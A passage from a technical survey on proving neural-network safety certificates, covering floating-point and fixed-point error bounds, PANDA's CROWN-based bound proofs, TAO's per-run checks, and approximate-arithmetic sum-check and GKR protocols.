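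Let each input range from 0 to 255/256 in steps of 1/256. No point of this region is more than half a step from a grid input in any coordinate, so $r = 1/512$ and $Lr = 128/512 = 0.25$. With an assumed floating-point term of 0.0005, the threshold is

$$t = 0.082 + 0.25 + 0.0005 = 0.3325.$$

The grid term makes up three quarters of this and the floating-point term less than 0.2%. Fixed-point margins are whole multiples of 1/256, and 0.3325 is slightly more than 85/256, so the indicator marks an input unless its two scores differ by at least 86/256.

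The assumed value is realistic for a small 32-bit network. Suppose there are no biases and each neuron has $n$ inputs. The values are at most 1 at the input and 4, 16 and 64 after the three layers. Using row sums in a recurrence like Murray's gives error bounds of about $4nu$, $32nu$ and $192nu$, so the difference between two outputs is off by at most $384nu$. For $n = 20$ this is 0.00046. For $n = 64$ it is 0.0015, which would still leave the required difference at 86. In the 16-bit format, where $u = 2^{-11}$, even 20 inputs per neuron give a bound of about 3.8.

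A finer grid reduces the first two terms but not the floating-point one. The table uses the same number of bits for the grid and for the fixed-point values:

| Fractional bits | Fixed-point term | Grid term | Floating-point term | Threshold $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0820 | 0.2500 | 0.0005 | 0.3325 |
| 12 | 0.0051 | 0.0156 | 0.0005 | 0.0213 |
| 16 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0018 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.00006 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |

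The floating-point term becomes the largest of the three at 17 bits per input. With five inputs, the grid then has $2^{85}$ points, so a prover that checks every point would run into difficulty long before floating-point rounding became the main limit on the threshold.

If a sensor can deliver only the 8-bit grid values, the grid term disappears and $t$ is 0.0825. The scores must then differ by at least 22 units, as they did for fixed-point rounding alone. The floating-point term doesn't raise this minimum because it fits into the gap between 21 and 22.

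The certificate applies to the deployed program only if $F$ is correct for that program. Jia and Rinard point out that Winograd convolution, or a chip that uses a shorter format such as bfloat16 without warning, can invalidate a bound that assumes ordinary dot products. Murray avoided running the test networks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because its 32-bit code replaces very small numbers with zero. A certificate should therefore state which precision and which algorithms its floating-point term covers.

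### Deploying the certified integer network

The simplest way to remove the floating-point term is to run the fixed-point network itself. The program and the certified network are then the same function, so $E$ and $F$ both disappear. If the network also receives only grid inputs, the grid term disappears too, and $t$ can be 0. As long as nothing overflows, different chips also give the same result.

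Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route to practical soundness. Jia and Rinard suggest a version that works on floating-point hardware. If all weights are multiples of one number and all activations are multiples of another, every exact dot product is a multiple of the two numbers' product. As long as the hardware's error is less than half the spacing between these multiples, rounding the computed result to the nearest one gives the exact dot product.

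In the three-layer example, an ordinary 32-bit processor computes each dot product exactly, in whatever order it adds the products, provided that it really uses 32-bit precision. The weights and activations are multiples of 1/256, so their products are multiples of $2^{-16}$. The absolute values of the products for one neuron add up to at most about 64, or $2^{22}$ of these units, and the 32-bit format represents every whole number up to $2^{24}$ exactly. The program only has to round between layers in the same way as the certified network.

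The disadvantage is that the owner has to replace the original program, and the integer version may be less accurate, though the loss can be small. *ZKTorch* (2025) describes a system that proves the outputs of integer versions of all the models in MLPerf Edge, a standard set of benchmarks, and reports the same level of accuracy as the standard versions. Individual outputs can still differ from those of the original network, but that doesn't weaken the certificate, which describes the integer version that runs.

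### Floating-point operations inside the certificate

An owner who wants to keep the floating-point program can instead encode its operations in the field. A floating-point addition has to align the two numbers, add them, shift the result and round it, all of which takes many logic gates. Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision*, cite the sizes of earlier circuits and estimate from them the cost of one GELU activation:

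| | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per addition | 2,456 | 15,637 |
| Gates per multiplication | 8,854 | 44,899 |
| Constraints for one GELU | 1.3 million | 6.8 million |

At these sizes, a 32-bit dot product with 1,024 terms needs about 11.6 million gates, but an integer dot product of the same length can be a single expression in the field.

Riasi and colleagues' own system, ZIP, proves the result of a 64-bit activation function with only a few thousand constraints. The server first computes the activation $y$ of a value $v$ in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. It then selects a polynomial $f$ that approximates the function near $v$ from a small public table, which has 70 entries for GELU. The proof shows that the polynomial comes from the right row of the table and that

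$$|y - f(v)| \le \delta\,|f(v)|$$

for a small error bound $\delta$. The network continues with $y$ and not with the approximation, so approximation errors don't build up from layer to layer in an honest run. For the additions and multiplications in linear layers, ZIP uses an existing technique. Riasi and colleagues acknowledge that proving and verifying take longer than with fixed-point systems.

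This method was designed for proofs of a single output. In a counting certificate, it would give each input many valid traces, because many values of $y$ satisfy the inequality. A nonzero count would then no longer be a number of inputs, and the check that every input has exactly one trace would fail. A count of zero would still be meaningful, and would even cover programs whose mathematical libraries compute GELU slightly differently.

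For ReLU networks, ZIP's shortcut doesn't help much. ReLU causes no rounding, so almost all the floating-point work is in the dot products.

Encoding the operations exactly also means choosing their order. A circuit that adds $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0, so its certificate doesn't apply to a program that adds in a different order and gets 1. In principle, a certificate could count over all orders as well as all inputs, but for one dot product with 1,024 terms, specifying just the order of the terms would take about 8,770 more bits.

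Yao and colleagues say a proof system can either fix the order of the floating-point operations, which is slower and limits the choice of hardware, or allow a range of results, which they say current machine-learning proof systems don't support. The bound $F$ covers every order and adds only 0.0005 to the threshold in the example, so encoding the floating-point operations doesn't seem worthwhile for 32-bit programs of this size.

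### Checking each run within a tolerance

A certificate assumes that the deployed program stays within $F$ of the real-valued network. On someone else's hardware, the user may want evidence that it actually does. TAO, the system by Yao and colleagues, checks individual runs without requiring identical results. It works as follows:

1. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights and to the graph of operations, along with the differences that normally occur between chips for each operation.
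2. A provider runs the model and posts a commitment to the input and output.
3. During a limited period, anyone can repeat the run and challenge the result if it differs by more than the permitted amount.
4. The provider then splits the graph into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output is too far off. They repeat this until a single operation remains.
5. For this operation, a worst-case rounding bound settles the dispute, or a committee votes using the tighter measured tolerances.

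If nobody objects in time, the result becomes final. With ten parts per round, a graph of a thousand operations takes three rounds.

In tests on four kinds of graphics processor, the measured tolerances for language models were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. Yao and colleagues also tried to change a model's answer with errors small enough to pass. They never succeeded against the measured tolerances, but up to 2.4% of attempts on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded against the worst-case bounds alone. TAO slowed that model by only 0.3%.

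A counting certificate covers all inputs in advance but relies on a description of the program, while TAO checks a single actual run on one input. TAO's check comes after the result, which may be too late for an aircraft. It also works only if someone repeats the run and the committee has an honest majority. To use TAO's tolerances in the guarantee above, one would still have to combine them across all operations into a bound on the margin.

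### Tying the certificate to the model in use

A provider could obtain a certificate for a safe network and then serve a cheaper or altered one. If the weights are public and the user runs the program, a cryptographic hash of the weights file is enough to prevent this. The verifier builds the violation indicator from the file with that hash, and the user checks that the program loads the same file. If the certificate uses rounded weights, the verifier should round them itself so the provider can't substitute different numbers.

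A remote service requires more, because the user never sees the file. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the usual solution, in which the provider publishes a commitment to the weights and attaches to every answer a proof that the committed model produced it. ZIP works the same way, and Riasi and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor could check the commitment beforehand. For a counting certificate, the auditor would have to confirm that the committed weights are the ones in the violation indicator.

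The weights alone don't determine the program's behaviour. In experiments by Szász and colleagues, the same weights gave 98.11% accuracy in one environment and 0.11% in another. TAO's commitment for each run therefore includes the graph of operations, the type of device, the versions of its numerical routines and the number formats. A counting certificate needs a similar record that also includes the preprocessing and, for an integer network, the scale and the rounding rule.

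## Certificates that check bounds over intervals instead of counting points

A counting certificate depends on a grid, which often has far too many points for a prover to go through. Some certificates avoid the grid. The prover calculates a bound on the network's output over a whole continuous region, then proves in a finite field that the calculation is correct.

Zhong and colleagues built PANDA, a system of this kind, for model owners who want to keep their weights secret, such as a hospital whose model might reveal patient data. PANDA is meant to prove local robustness around one chosen input.

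### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

PANDA follows CROWN, an algorithm that encloses each neuron's value between two linear functions of the network's inputs. One tent from the network of 16 tents is enough to show how. With $v$ as the position within a gap, in units of 1/64, and $R(z) = \max(0, z)$, the tent is

$$t(v) = R(v-1) - 2R(v-2) + R(v-3), \qquad 0 \le v \le 4.$$

CROWN replaces each ReLU with a straight line. To get an upper bound on $t$, it needs lines above the two ReLUs with positive weights and a line below the one with a negative weight:

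$$R(v-1) \le \tfrac34 v, \qquad R(v-3) \le \tfrac14 v, \qquad R(v-2) \ge a(v-2).$$

The upper lines connect the two ends of each ReLU's graph over the gap. The lower line's slope $a$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The three lines give $t(v) \le v - 2a(v-2)$. A linear function is largest at one end of an interval, so the bound is 4 for $a = 0$ or $a = 1$ and 2 for $a = 1/2$. These bounds are loose, since the tent's true maximum is 1, but they hold at every point of the gap and so cover the tent, which a count over the grid points misses.

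The lines for a ReLU depend on the range of its input, so in a deeper network CROWN works through the layers in order. For each neuron, it starts from the weighted sum that defines the neuron and goes backwards, replacing the previous layer's activations with lines and writing those neurons in terms of the layer before, until only the network's inputs remain. The resulting linear functions reach their extremes at corners of the input region, and these extremes give the neuron's range. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, the work grows as $m^2 n^3$.

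The PANDA prover runs CROWN on scaled integers, commits to the weights and all intermediate results, and proves that they satisfy CROWN's equations. The proofs for matrix products use sum-check, summing over matrix entries rather than inputs.

PANDA proves that one valid calculation exists, so the dangerous errors in its constraints are missing checks rather than extra ones. The same is true of a proof of a single inference.

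### Why four points are enough for a curve

For a ReLU, the verifier can easily confirm that the lines are valid by checking that the upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval and that the lower line passes through zero with a slope between 0 and 1. Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so a line that is above the curve at both ends might cross it in between. The prover can search for good lines outside the proof, but the proof must still show that they are valid at infinitely many points.

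Both functions are S-shaped. The slope of the curve $\sigma$ rises to its maximum $B$ at $z = 0$ and then falls. Let $h(z) = az + b$, with $0 < a \le B$, be a proposed upper line on the interval from $l$ to $u$, and let $f(z) = h(z) - \sigma(z)$ be the gap between line and curve. The line is valid if $f$ is never negative on the interval.

A smooth function on an interval takes its smallest value either at an end or where its derivative is zero. The derivative of the gap is $a - \sigma'(z)$, which is zero only where the curve and the line have the same slope. Because the curve is S-shaped, this happens at one point $z_1 \le 0$ and one point $z_2 \ge 0$, which coincide if $a = B$. So if the gap is nonnegative at $l$, $u$, $z_1$ and $z_2$, it is nonnegative on the whole interval.

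This test is stricter than necessary, because $z_1$ or $z_2$ may lie outside the interval, where the line is allowed to dip below the curve. The prover could say which points are outside, but that would leak information about $l$ and $u$, and so about the secret weights. Zhong and colleagues instead use four conditions that are the same in every case:

$$f(l) \ge 0, \qquad f(u) \ge 0, \qquad f(z_1) \ge 0, \qquad (u - z_2)\,f(z_2) \ge 0.$$

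If $z_2$ is inside the interval and below $u$, the factor $u - z_2$ is positive, so the last condition requires the line to be on or above the curve at $z_2$. If $z_2$ is beyond $u$, the factor is negative, so the line has to be on or below the curve at $z_2$. The paper proves that CROWN's own lines always meet all four conditions. For lower lines, $z_1$ and $z_2$ swap roles.

For tanh on the interval from −1.5 to 0.2, CROWN uses the line through the two ends of the curve, $h(z) = 0.649z + 0.068$. The curve has the same slope as the line at −0.682 and 0.682. At −0.682 the line is 0.218 above tanh. At 0.682, which is outside the interval, the line is 0.083 below tanh. The product there is $(0.2 - 0.682)(-0.083) \approx 0.040$, which is positive, so the line passes the test. If the line were raised by 0.1, it would still be a valid bound, but the product would be negative and it would fail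 the test.

### What rounded tables do to the argument

The proof so far assumes exact values of $\sigma$ and its slope. PANDA looks both up in finite public tables, which contain only rounded values and usually don't include the exact point where the slopes agree.

Suppose the tables have eight fractional bits and round to the nearest value. At $z = 226/256$, they give 181/256 for tanh and 1/2 for its slope. The line $z/2 + 68/256$ then satisfies all four conditions on the interval from 0 to 1, because it equals the table's value at 226/256 and is above the curve at the other three points. But the true value of tanh at 226/256 is about 181.2/256, so the line is 0.0008 too low there and is not a valid upper bound.

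A small allowance $\eta$ would fix this. The prover would raise each upper line by $\eta$, and the test would subtract $\eta$ from the gap in every condition. CROWN's lines would still pass, apart from rounding in the calculation itself. An accepted line would be valid if $\eta$ covered the errors in the tables.

Zhong and colleagues also describe a version that saves memory by omitting the slope table. It locates the required point to within $\delta$ by comparing $a$ with the slopes of two chords of the curve, each of length $\delta$. They note that the four conditions must still hold at the exact point. For tanh, a shift of up to $\delta$ changes the gap by at most $0.385\,\delta^2$, because the gap's derivative is zero at the exact point. With $\delta = 1/256$, this is about 0.000006, far less than the rounding error in the values of tanh.

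### Rounding bounds outward

Errors in one layer's bounds pass through the weights of later layers and can grow there. The tables are only one source of such errors. PANDA also rounds whenever it rescales a number, and it always rounds down. This is safe for a lower bound but not for an upper bound. With eight fractional bits, a neuron whose value ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 gets one of these intervals:

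- Rounding both ends down gives 76/256 to 179/256, or about 0.297 to 0.699.
- Rounding outward gives 76/256 to 180/256, or about 0.297 to 0.703.

Rounding an upper bound of 0.7 down to 179/256 leaves 0.7 outside the interval. If the rule forbids values above 179/256, a check on the narrower interval would certify a neuron that breaks the rule. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval never becomes narrower.

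Rounding up is no harder to prove than rounding down, because the circuit replaces $v = qB + r$ with $v = qB - r$ and keeps the same range check on $r$. The coefficients of CROWN's linear functions need more care, because the safe rounding direction depends on the sign of the value each coefficient multiplies. An encoder could round them either way and add the largest possible error to the constant term.

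Outside cryptography, some verifiers account for rounding errors in their bounds. *ERAN*, a collection from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab that includes DeepZ, is sound under floating-point arithmetic except where RefineZono and RefinePoly call an optimisation solver. But Szász and colleagues fooled verifiers including DeepZ with unusual orders of addition.

Azkaban (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) proves the results of a DeepZ-style analysis in zero knowledge (without revealing the weights). DeepZ writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, which lets related errors cancel. According to Zhong and colleagues, Azkaban uses interval analysis of its fixed-point arithmetic to ensure that the bounds remain sound after quantization. They report that PANDA's proofs are faster to produce and much smaller, but PANDA lacks this guarantee, which seems worth a slower proof when the claim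 is about safety. They name Azkaban's analysis as a possible way to give PANDA the same guarantee.

### Results and drift

Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA on one processor core, using 14-bit numbers for all networks except the fairness model, which used 8-bit numbers. Drift is the difference between PANDA's output bounds and those of ordinary CROWN.

| Network | Activation | Time to prove | Time to verify | CROWN alone | Drift |
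|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer of 20 | ReLU | 22.8 s | 0.97 s | 0.0001 s | 0.02% |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 1,024 | ReLU | 101.6 s | 4.6 s | 0.22 s | 0.03% |
| Digits, three hidden layers of 1,024 | ReLU | 226.1 s | 9.6 s | 0.44 s | −0.01% |
| Digits, three hidden layers of 1,024 | Sigmoid | 327.5 s | 14.1 s | 0.47 s | 2.48% |
| Digits, three hidden layers of 1,024 | Tanh | 333.9 s | 14.3 s | 0.46 s | 6.33% |
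| Fairness model, layers of 8 and 2 | ReLU | 34.9 s | 1.2 s | 0.00001 s | −12.60% |

The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters, and the slowest proof takes less than six minutes. Table lookups account for most of the proving time, which is partly why sigmoid and tanh take longer than ReLU. The tested software uses versions of the protocols that don't hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that hiding them would increase the proving time by a small constant factor.

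FairProof, the predecessor to PANDA, handles only networks with around 100 parameters. It proves robustness and local fairness, which means changing a characteristic such as race or gender doesn't change the network's decision about a person. FairProof works through the possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, whose number can grow exponentially. On the fairness model, it took 66 seconds to produce a proof, about twice as long as PANDA, but the proof was 19 kilobytes, compared with 4 megabytes for PANDA, and took 0.02 seconds to verify. On the smallest digit network, its preparation phase took 32 minutes. Of the five proofs that followed, four timed out after an hour and one ran out of memory at 512 gibibytes. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) builds on FairProof with a probabilistic method.

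For the ReLU networks in the table that classify digits, drift is at most 0.03% in either direction, though a specially trained version of the two-hidden-layer network has −0.18%. The paper says drift is limited to single-digit percentages, but the fairness model has −12.60%, measured in a single test with the coarser 8-bit numbers.

The paper doesn't define the sign of drift, so the −12.60% could mean that PANDA's bound is tighter than CROWN's or looser. Suppose CROWN proves that a competing label's score minus the correct label's score is at most −2, and PANDA gives −2.25, which is tighter by 0.25. Dividing the change of −0.25 by CROWN's bound of −2 gives a drift of +12.5%, while dividing it by the bound's absolute value, 2, gives −12.5%. A bound tighter than CROWN's may still be correct, since CROWN's bounds usually leave some slack.

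Zhong and colleagues ran PANDA only on claims that CROWN had already certified, and PANDA accepted all of them. This is little evidence of safety, because the dangerous error would be for PANDA to accept a claim that CROWN rejects, and these tests couldn't reveal it.

Small measured drift doesn't rule out large errors on other networks either. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) shows that any network has an equivalent version whose computation can be steered by adversarially chosen errors, each small enough to look like ordinary approximation. PANDA's fixed rounding rule prevents a prover from choosing the errors freely, but a dishonest owner can still choose the weights.

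Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this gap. An accepted proof establishes that the committed integers satisfy the quantized version of CROWN's constraints. To conclude that even the quantized network is robust, one would also have to prove that these constraints are numerically sound. Zhong and colleagues haven't proved this, and they make no claim about floating-point programs.

### Bounds or counts

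A sound version of PANDA would avoid several steps that a counting certificate needs. Because it would not count inputs, no total could wrap around and no input could be left out. Its bounds would cover the continuous region, so it would need no grid and no Lipschitz argument for the gaps between grid points. It would still have to keep the numbers inside the calculation from wrapping around modulo the prime and account for rounding in the deployed program. PANDA's public statement includes the limit that the final bound must meet, and lowering this limit from 0 to $-F$ would leave room for the program's floating-point error.

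A bound certificate can fail to prove that a safe network is safe. If the rule allows outputs up to 1.5, the tent network is safe everywhere, but the best bound on one gap is 2. Over the whole interval, even the best choice of slopes for all 16 tents gives a bound of 256. Cutting the interval into 32 equal pieces lowers the bound on each piece to 1, the true maximum, but each piece then needs its own proof. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

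This also limits CROWN in practice. It certified at least 93 of up to 100 digits for every digit network in the tests, but only 3 of 100 claims for a network that detects text written by robots. Some of the other 97 claims may be false, but CROWN gives the same result for a false claim as for a true one that its bounds are too loose to prove. A correct counting certificate doesn't have this looseness, because its count is exact on the grid.

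Bound certificates are mainly useful when the owner wants to hide the weights. If the weights are public, the user can run CROWN on the largest ReLU network in 0.44 seconds, while verifying PANDA's proof takes 9.6 seconds. The user can also choose an implementation of CROWN that rounds outward. If the user's input is secret as well as the weights, SecureCROWN, from Song, Luan and colleagues' *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026), lets the owner and user compute the bounds together, as long as both follow the protocol. Counting certificates are useful even when the weights are public, because the user can't go through $2^{80}$ inputs.

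A prover could also use bounds to reduce the computation needed for counting. If a sound bound shows that the fixed-point network is safe throughout a box, every grid input in that box contributes 0 to the count, and the prover needs to add up only the remaining boxes. The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues already divides the input region in this way. For networks with a few inputs and large safe areas, this might make counting feasible on some grids that are far too large to enumerate.

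## Proof systems that tolerate approximate arithmetic

A certificate in a finite field describes integers, so someone has to round the network's numbers to integers before proving anything about it. Encoding the floating-point operations exactly avoids this but is much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that a floating-point proof of one of a language model's 48 blocks would take 33.87 hours for a single input token, compared with 95.46 seconds for an integer version. Another option is to use real or complex numbers instead of a finite field. The prover and the verifier then exchange these numbers, compute them approximately and accept small differences.

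### Rounding as a polynomial

An earlier paper, *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* (Chen, Cheon and colleagues, 2019), keeps the algebra exact but makes rounding more efficient. It uses integers modulo $p^e$, which have $e$ digits in base $p$. A polynomial of degree less than $ep$ can round such an integer down to a multiple of $p$ by replacing its last digit with zero. Modulo 4, for example, $x - x^2$ turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 0, 2 and 2. A circuit can evaluate such a polynomial directly, so the prover doesn't have to supply quotients and remainders. In a large prime field, a polynomial that rounds every element would have a degree close to $p$.

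If $e$ is greater than 1, the integers modulo $p^e$ are not a field, and a polynomial can have more roots than its degree. For example, $x^2$ is zero modulo 9 at 0, 3 and 6. Chen, Cheon and colleagues therefore had to adapt the proof protocol, and they use a larger number system, called a Galois ring, to keep it sound when $p$ is small. In a 12-deep chain of 128 × 128 matrix products with 16 fractional bits, proving each product took 3 minutes instead of 2.5 hours.

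Their proof still describes one particular rounding procedure exactly, and its numbers wrap around modulo $p^e$. It reduces the work of proving the rounding but doesn't bring the rounded network any closer to the real-valued one.

### Sum-check with a tolerance

At the cryptography conference Eurocrypt in 2026, Bitan and colleagues presented a version of sum-check in which both parties may compute approximately. The prover claims that the sum of a polynomial $V$ over all 0/1 assignments to its $n$ variables is close to a number $H$. The rounds are the same as in ordinary sum-check, with these changes:

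- Every arithmetic operation may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$.
- The verifier draws its challenges from a finite set $S$. For real numbers, $S$ consists of evenly spaced points in an interval, and for complex numbers, of evenly spaced points on the unit circle.
- In round $k$, the two sides of the check may differ by up to $\delta/2^{k-1}$. In the final comparison with $V$ they may differ by up to $\delta/2^n$.

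The tolerance shrinks because the prover adds up fewer terms in later rounds and so accumulates less rounding error.

Ordinary sum-check is sound because a nonzero polynomial of low degree is rarely zero at a random point. If the verifier tolerates small errors, a cheating prover only needs the difference between its polynomial and the true one to be small at that point. For example, $x^2$ is zero only at 0, but it is at most 0.01 on a tenth of the interval from 0 to 1.

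Remez's 1936 inequality limits how often this can happen. If a polynomial of degree $d$ has absolute value at most $c$ on a fraction $\mu$ of an interval, its absolute value is at most $(4/\mu)^d c$ on the whole interval. A polynomial that is large somewhere on the interval can therefore be small on only a limited fraction of the challenges.

### Shrinking an error a little in each round

A prover can exploit the tolerance. Suppose it claims that the 16-input network has no violations, when it has 13. The true first polynomial is $8 - 3X$, but the prover sends $8 - 16X$, whose values at 0 and 1 are 8 and −8. These sum to 0, so the check passes. The two polynomials differ by $13X$, so a challenge $r_1$ between 0 and 1 reduces the error from 13 to $13r_1$. The prover can repeat this in every round.

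With the challenges 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, an error of 13 in the count falls to 2.6, 0.78, 0.39 and finally 0.039. If $\delta = 1$, the final tolerance is 1/16, or 0.0625, so the verifier accepts the wrong count. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the strategy succeeds only about once in 150,000 runs.

This kind of gradual progress is impossible in a finite field, where a wrong value is never nearly right. Over the real numbers, it becomes more effective as the number of variables grows. A typical challenge multiplies the error by about 0.37, while the tolerance only halves. Over 30 rounds, the error shrinks about 10,000 times more than the tolerance. A prover whose initial error is $10{,}000\,\delta$ would therefore succeed almost half the time.

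Bitan and colleagues prove a bound that covers every strategy. If the claimed sum is wrong by more than $\Delta$, the verifier accepts with probability at most

$$\frac{nd}{|S|} + 2^n \left(\frac{(n+1)\,\delta}{\Delta}\right)^{1/c_d},$$

where $d$ is the degree in each variable and $c_d$ is about $3d$ for real numbers and $2d$ for complex ones. The first term is the error of ordinary sum-check. The second bounds the chance that the challenges shrink an error of $\Delta$ until it fits within the tolerance. In the 16-input example with real numbers and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the second term is about 4.6%. This is far above the success rate of the strategy just described, so either better strategies exist or the bound is loose.

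The proof tracks the error across all the rounds together. More simply, one could pick a factor by which the error is unlikely to shrink in any single round, then assume that it shrinks by that factor every time. For 30 variables of degree 2 and a soundness error of 1/2, that simpler argument requires $\Delta$ to be about $2^{444}$ times $\delta$ over the real numbers, while the theorem requires about $2^{192}$ times.

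### The precision needed for an inner product

In the main worked application in Bitan and colleagues' paper, two hospitals each hold a list of $2^{30}$ numbers. The data owner wants to show that the lists are essentially uncorrelated, meaning that their inner product is close to 0. Sending a whole list would take far too much communication, but sum-check takes only 30 rounds, with a polynomial of degree 2 in each variable.

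With complex numbers, a soundness error of 1/2 requires $\Delta$ to be $2^{111}$ times $\delta$, so the computation needs 111 extra bits of precision. Reducing the error to $2^{-30}$ requires 227 extra bits. These figures come from optimising the bound numerically, while the simpler formula above gives about 132 and 243. The smaller error also requires more possible challenges, because with 240 the term $nd/|S|$ alone is 1/4.

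An honest prover needs extra precision to keep its rounding errors within the tolerance. The theorem requires $\delta$ to be at least on the order of $d \cdot 2^n \varepsilon$, which adds a little over 30 bits in this example.

Exact sum-check over the real numbers needs much longer numbers than the approximate protocol. For a soundness error of $2^{-\lambda}$, each round adds about $d\lambda$ bits, so the total grows as $nd\lambda$. With $n = 30$ variables, degree $d = 2$ and $\lambda = 30$, that is roughly 1,800 bits. In the approximate protocol, the precision grows as $n + nd + d\lambda$, so reducing the soundness error adds far fewer bits.

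Working modulo a random prime needs only about $\log(nd)$ bits plus a constant multiple of $\lambda$, so the approximate protocol does not generally use shorter numbers. Bitan and colleagues argue that it is still attractive because the prover performs fewer operations at full precision and can use floating-point hardware.

### Stored certificates lose most of their security

The figures for the inner product apply when a live verifier chooses the challenges. In a stored certificate, the challenges come from a hash function, so the prover can retry in private. Ordinary sum-check withstands this well because a retry helps only if it makes a false claim exactly true. In the approximate protocol, the prover can retry until the error shrinks by a modest factor, keep that message, and do the same in the next round.

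Over the complex numbers, the chance that one attempt makes enough progress is at most

$$\frac{d}{|S|} + 2\left(\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\right)^{1/(nd)}.$$

Bitan and colleagues describe an attack that nearly reaches this limit. For the inner product with 227 extra bits, the attack needs about 14 attempts per round, or about 400 hash evaluations in total. The proof would need roughly 6,000 extra bits to reduce the attack's chance of success per attempt to about $2^{-100}$. Running many copies of the proof in parallel might restore security without longer numbers, but this is a conjecture.

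### From sums to layered circuits

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta et al., 2026) extends the method to whole computations. It builds on the Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum (GKR) protocol, which applies to circuits made of layers of additions and multiplications. GKR uses sum-check to reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer before it in the computation. The final claim concerns only the inputs, and the verifier can check it directly.

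The approximate version has two thresholds, $\Delta_0 < \Delta$. If the claimed output is within $\Delta_0$ of the exact output, the verifier always accepts an honest prover. If the claimed output differs from the exact output by more than $\Delta$, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does. There is no guarantee between the thresholds. The exact output is the circuit's value without rounding, so the statement doesn't depend on a particular rounding rule.

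For each layer, a polynomial $\tilde V$ encodes the values of the gates. The protocol moves back one layer as follows:

1. Sum-check reduces the current claim to one about two values, $\tilde V(u)$ and $\tilde V(v)$, in the preceding layer. There are two because each gate has two inputs.
2. The prover sends $a$ and $b$ as approximations of these values, and the verifier checks that they fit the result of sum-check.
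3. The verifier draws a random number $\omega$ and continues with the single claim that $\tilde V(u) + \omega \tilde V(v)$ is close to $a + \omega b$.

Without the last step, the number of claims would double at every layer. The original GKR protocol merges the two claims by moving to a random point on the line through $u$ and $v$. That method doesn't work here because the error bounds apply on the unit circle, and a line between two points on the circle leaves it. For example, the midpoint between 1 and −1 is 0.

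Das and colleagues therefore leave $u$ and $v$ where they are and choose $\omega$ from the complex roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points on the unit circle. They also label the gates with roots of unity, such as 1 and −1, instead of 0 and 1. The prover must send $a$ and $b$ before it learns $\omega$. If $a$ and $b$ have errors $e_a$ and $e_b$, only a few values of $\omega$ can make the combined error $e_a + \omega e_b$ much smaller than the larger of the two.

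### Setting the thresholds backward

Each check has to allow for honest rounding without letting a large error disappear. Das and colleagues start from the final check, which can pass only if the remaining error is at most $5\Delta_0$. They then work backward to find how large the error must be at each earlier step. For a sum-check round to end with an error above $t$, it has to begin with an error above

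$$7\Delta_0 + \frac{h\,(t + \Delta_0)}{\alpha}.$$

Here $h$ is the number of possible values for each coordinate of a gate's label, and $\alpha$ controls the risk that the error shrinks too much. If there are $N$ possible challenges, this risk is at most $d(\alpha^{1/d} + 1/N)$.

With $h = 2$, $d = 2$ and $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, the risk per round is about 0.02% for large $N$. A round then has to begin with an error of about 1.2 billion times $\Delta_0$ to end with an error above $5\Delta_0$. Each earlier round multiplies this threshold by another 200 million, which takes about 28 bits. After working back to the output, Das and colleagues choose $\Delta_0$ small enough that the first threshold is at most $\Delta$. For a fixed $h$, the number of bits grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth.

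Checking each layer of a neural network separately within a tolerance gives no such guarantee. Zamir notes that this doesn't contradict approximate sum-check, whose analysis tracks how errors pass from one round to the next.

### What changes for a count of violations

Neither approximate protocol comes with an application to counting a network's violations, but the theorems show that such a certificate could prove an exact count if the violation indicator is 0 or 1 at every grid input and $\Delta = 1/4$. A claimed whole number is then either correct or wrong by at least 1, and an approximate proof rules out an error that large. Das and colleagues use the same threshold to get exact answers to yes-or-no questions.

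There is also no prime modulus, so the count of 13 violations in the 16-input example can't wrap around to 0, and neither the count nor the network's intermediate values have to stay below a modulus. But violations recorded as 1 and −1 would still cancel.

The random weights that help to prove a count of zero in a field are of little use with approximate arithmetic. If the coordinates of the random point are between 0 and 1, the weights of all $2^m$ grid inputs are nonnegative and add up to 1. Their average is $2^{-m}$, so a single violation's contribution could easily be smaller than the tolerance, whereas each violation adds 1 to the plain count.

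The main drawback is that the required precision grows with the number of variables. The table applies the theorem for complex numbers to an indicator of degree 2, with a soundness error of about $2^{-30}$.

| Count | Variables | Extra bits in the approximate protocol | Size of a suitable prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu grid, no trace | 80 | 443 | 128 bits |
| ACAS Xu grid, 1,000 neurons with 16 trace bits each | 16,080 | About 64,000 | 128 bits |
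| All 784-pixel images, no trace | 6,272 | About 25,000 | 6,273 bits, or 128 if random |

Honest rounding adds about one more bit per variable. At these lengths, ordinary floating-point hardware offers little advantage.

A tighter proof might lower these figures, but it couldn't remove the growth. When challenges are drawn from the unit circle, a cheating prover can add $(1+X)/3$ times the current error to the true polynomial. This factor is 1/3 at 0 and 2/3 at 1, which sum to 1, so the round check passes. A typical challenge then divides the error by 3, while the tolerance only halves. With 16,080 variables, stopping this strategy in even half of all runs takes about 9,400 extra bits.

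### Comparisons still need an exact encoding

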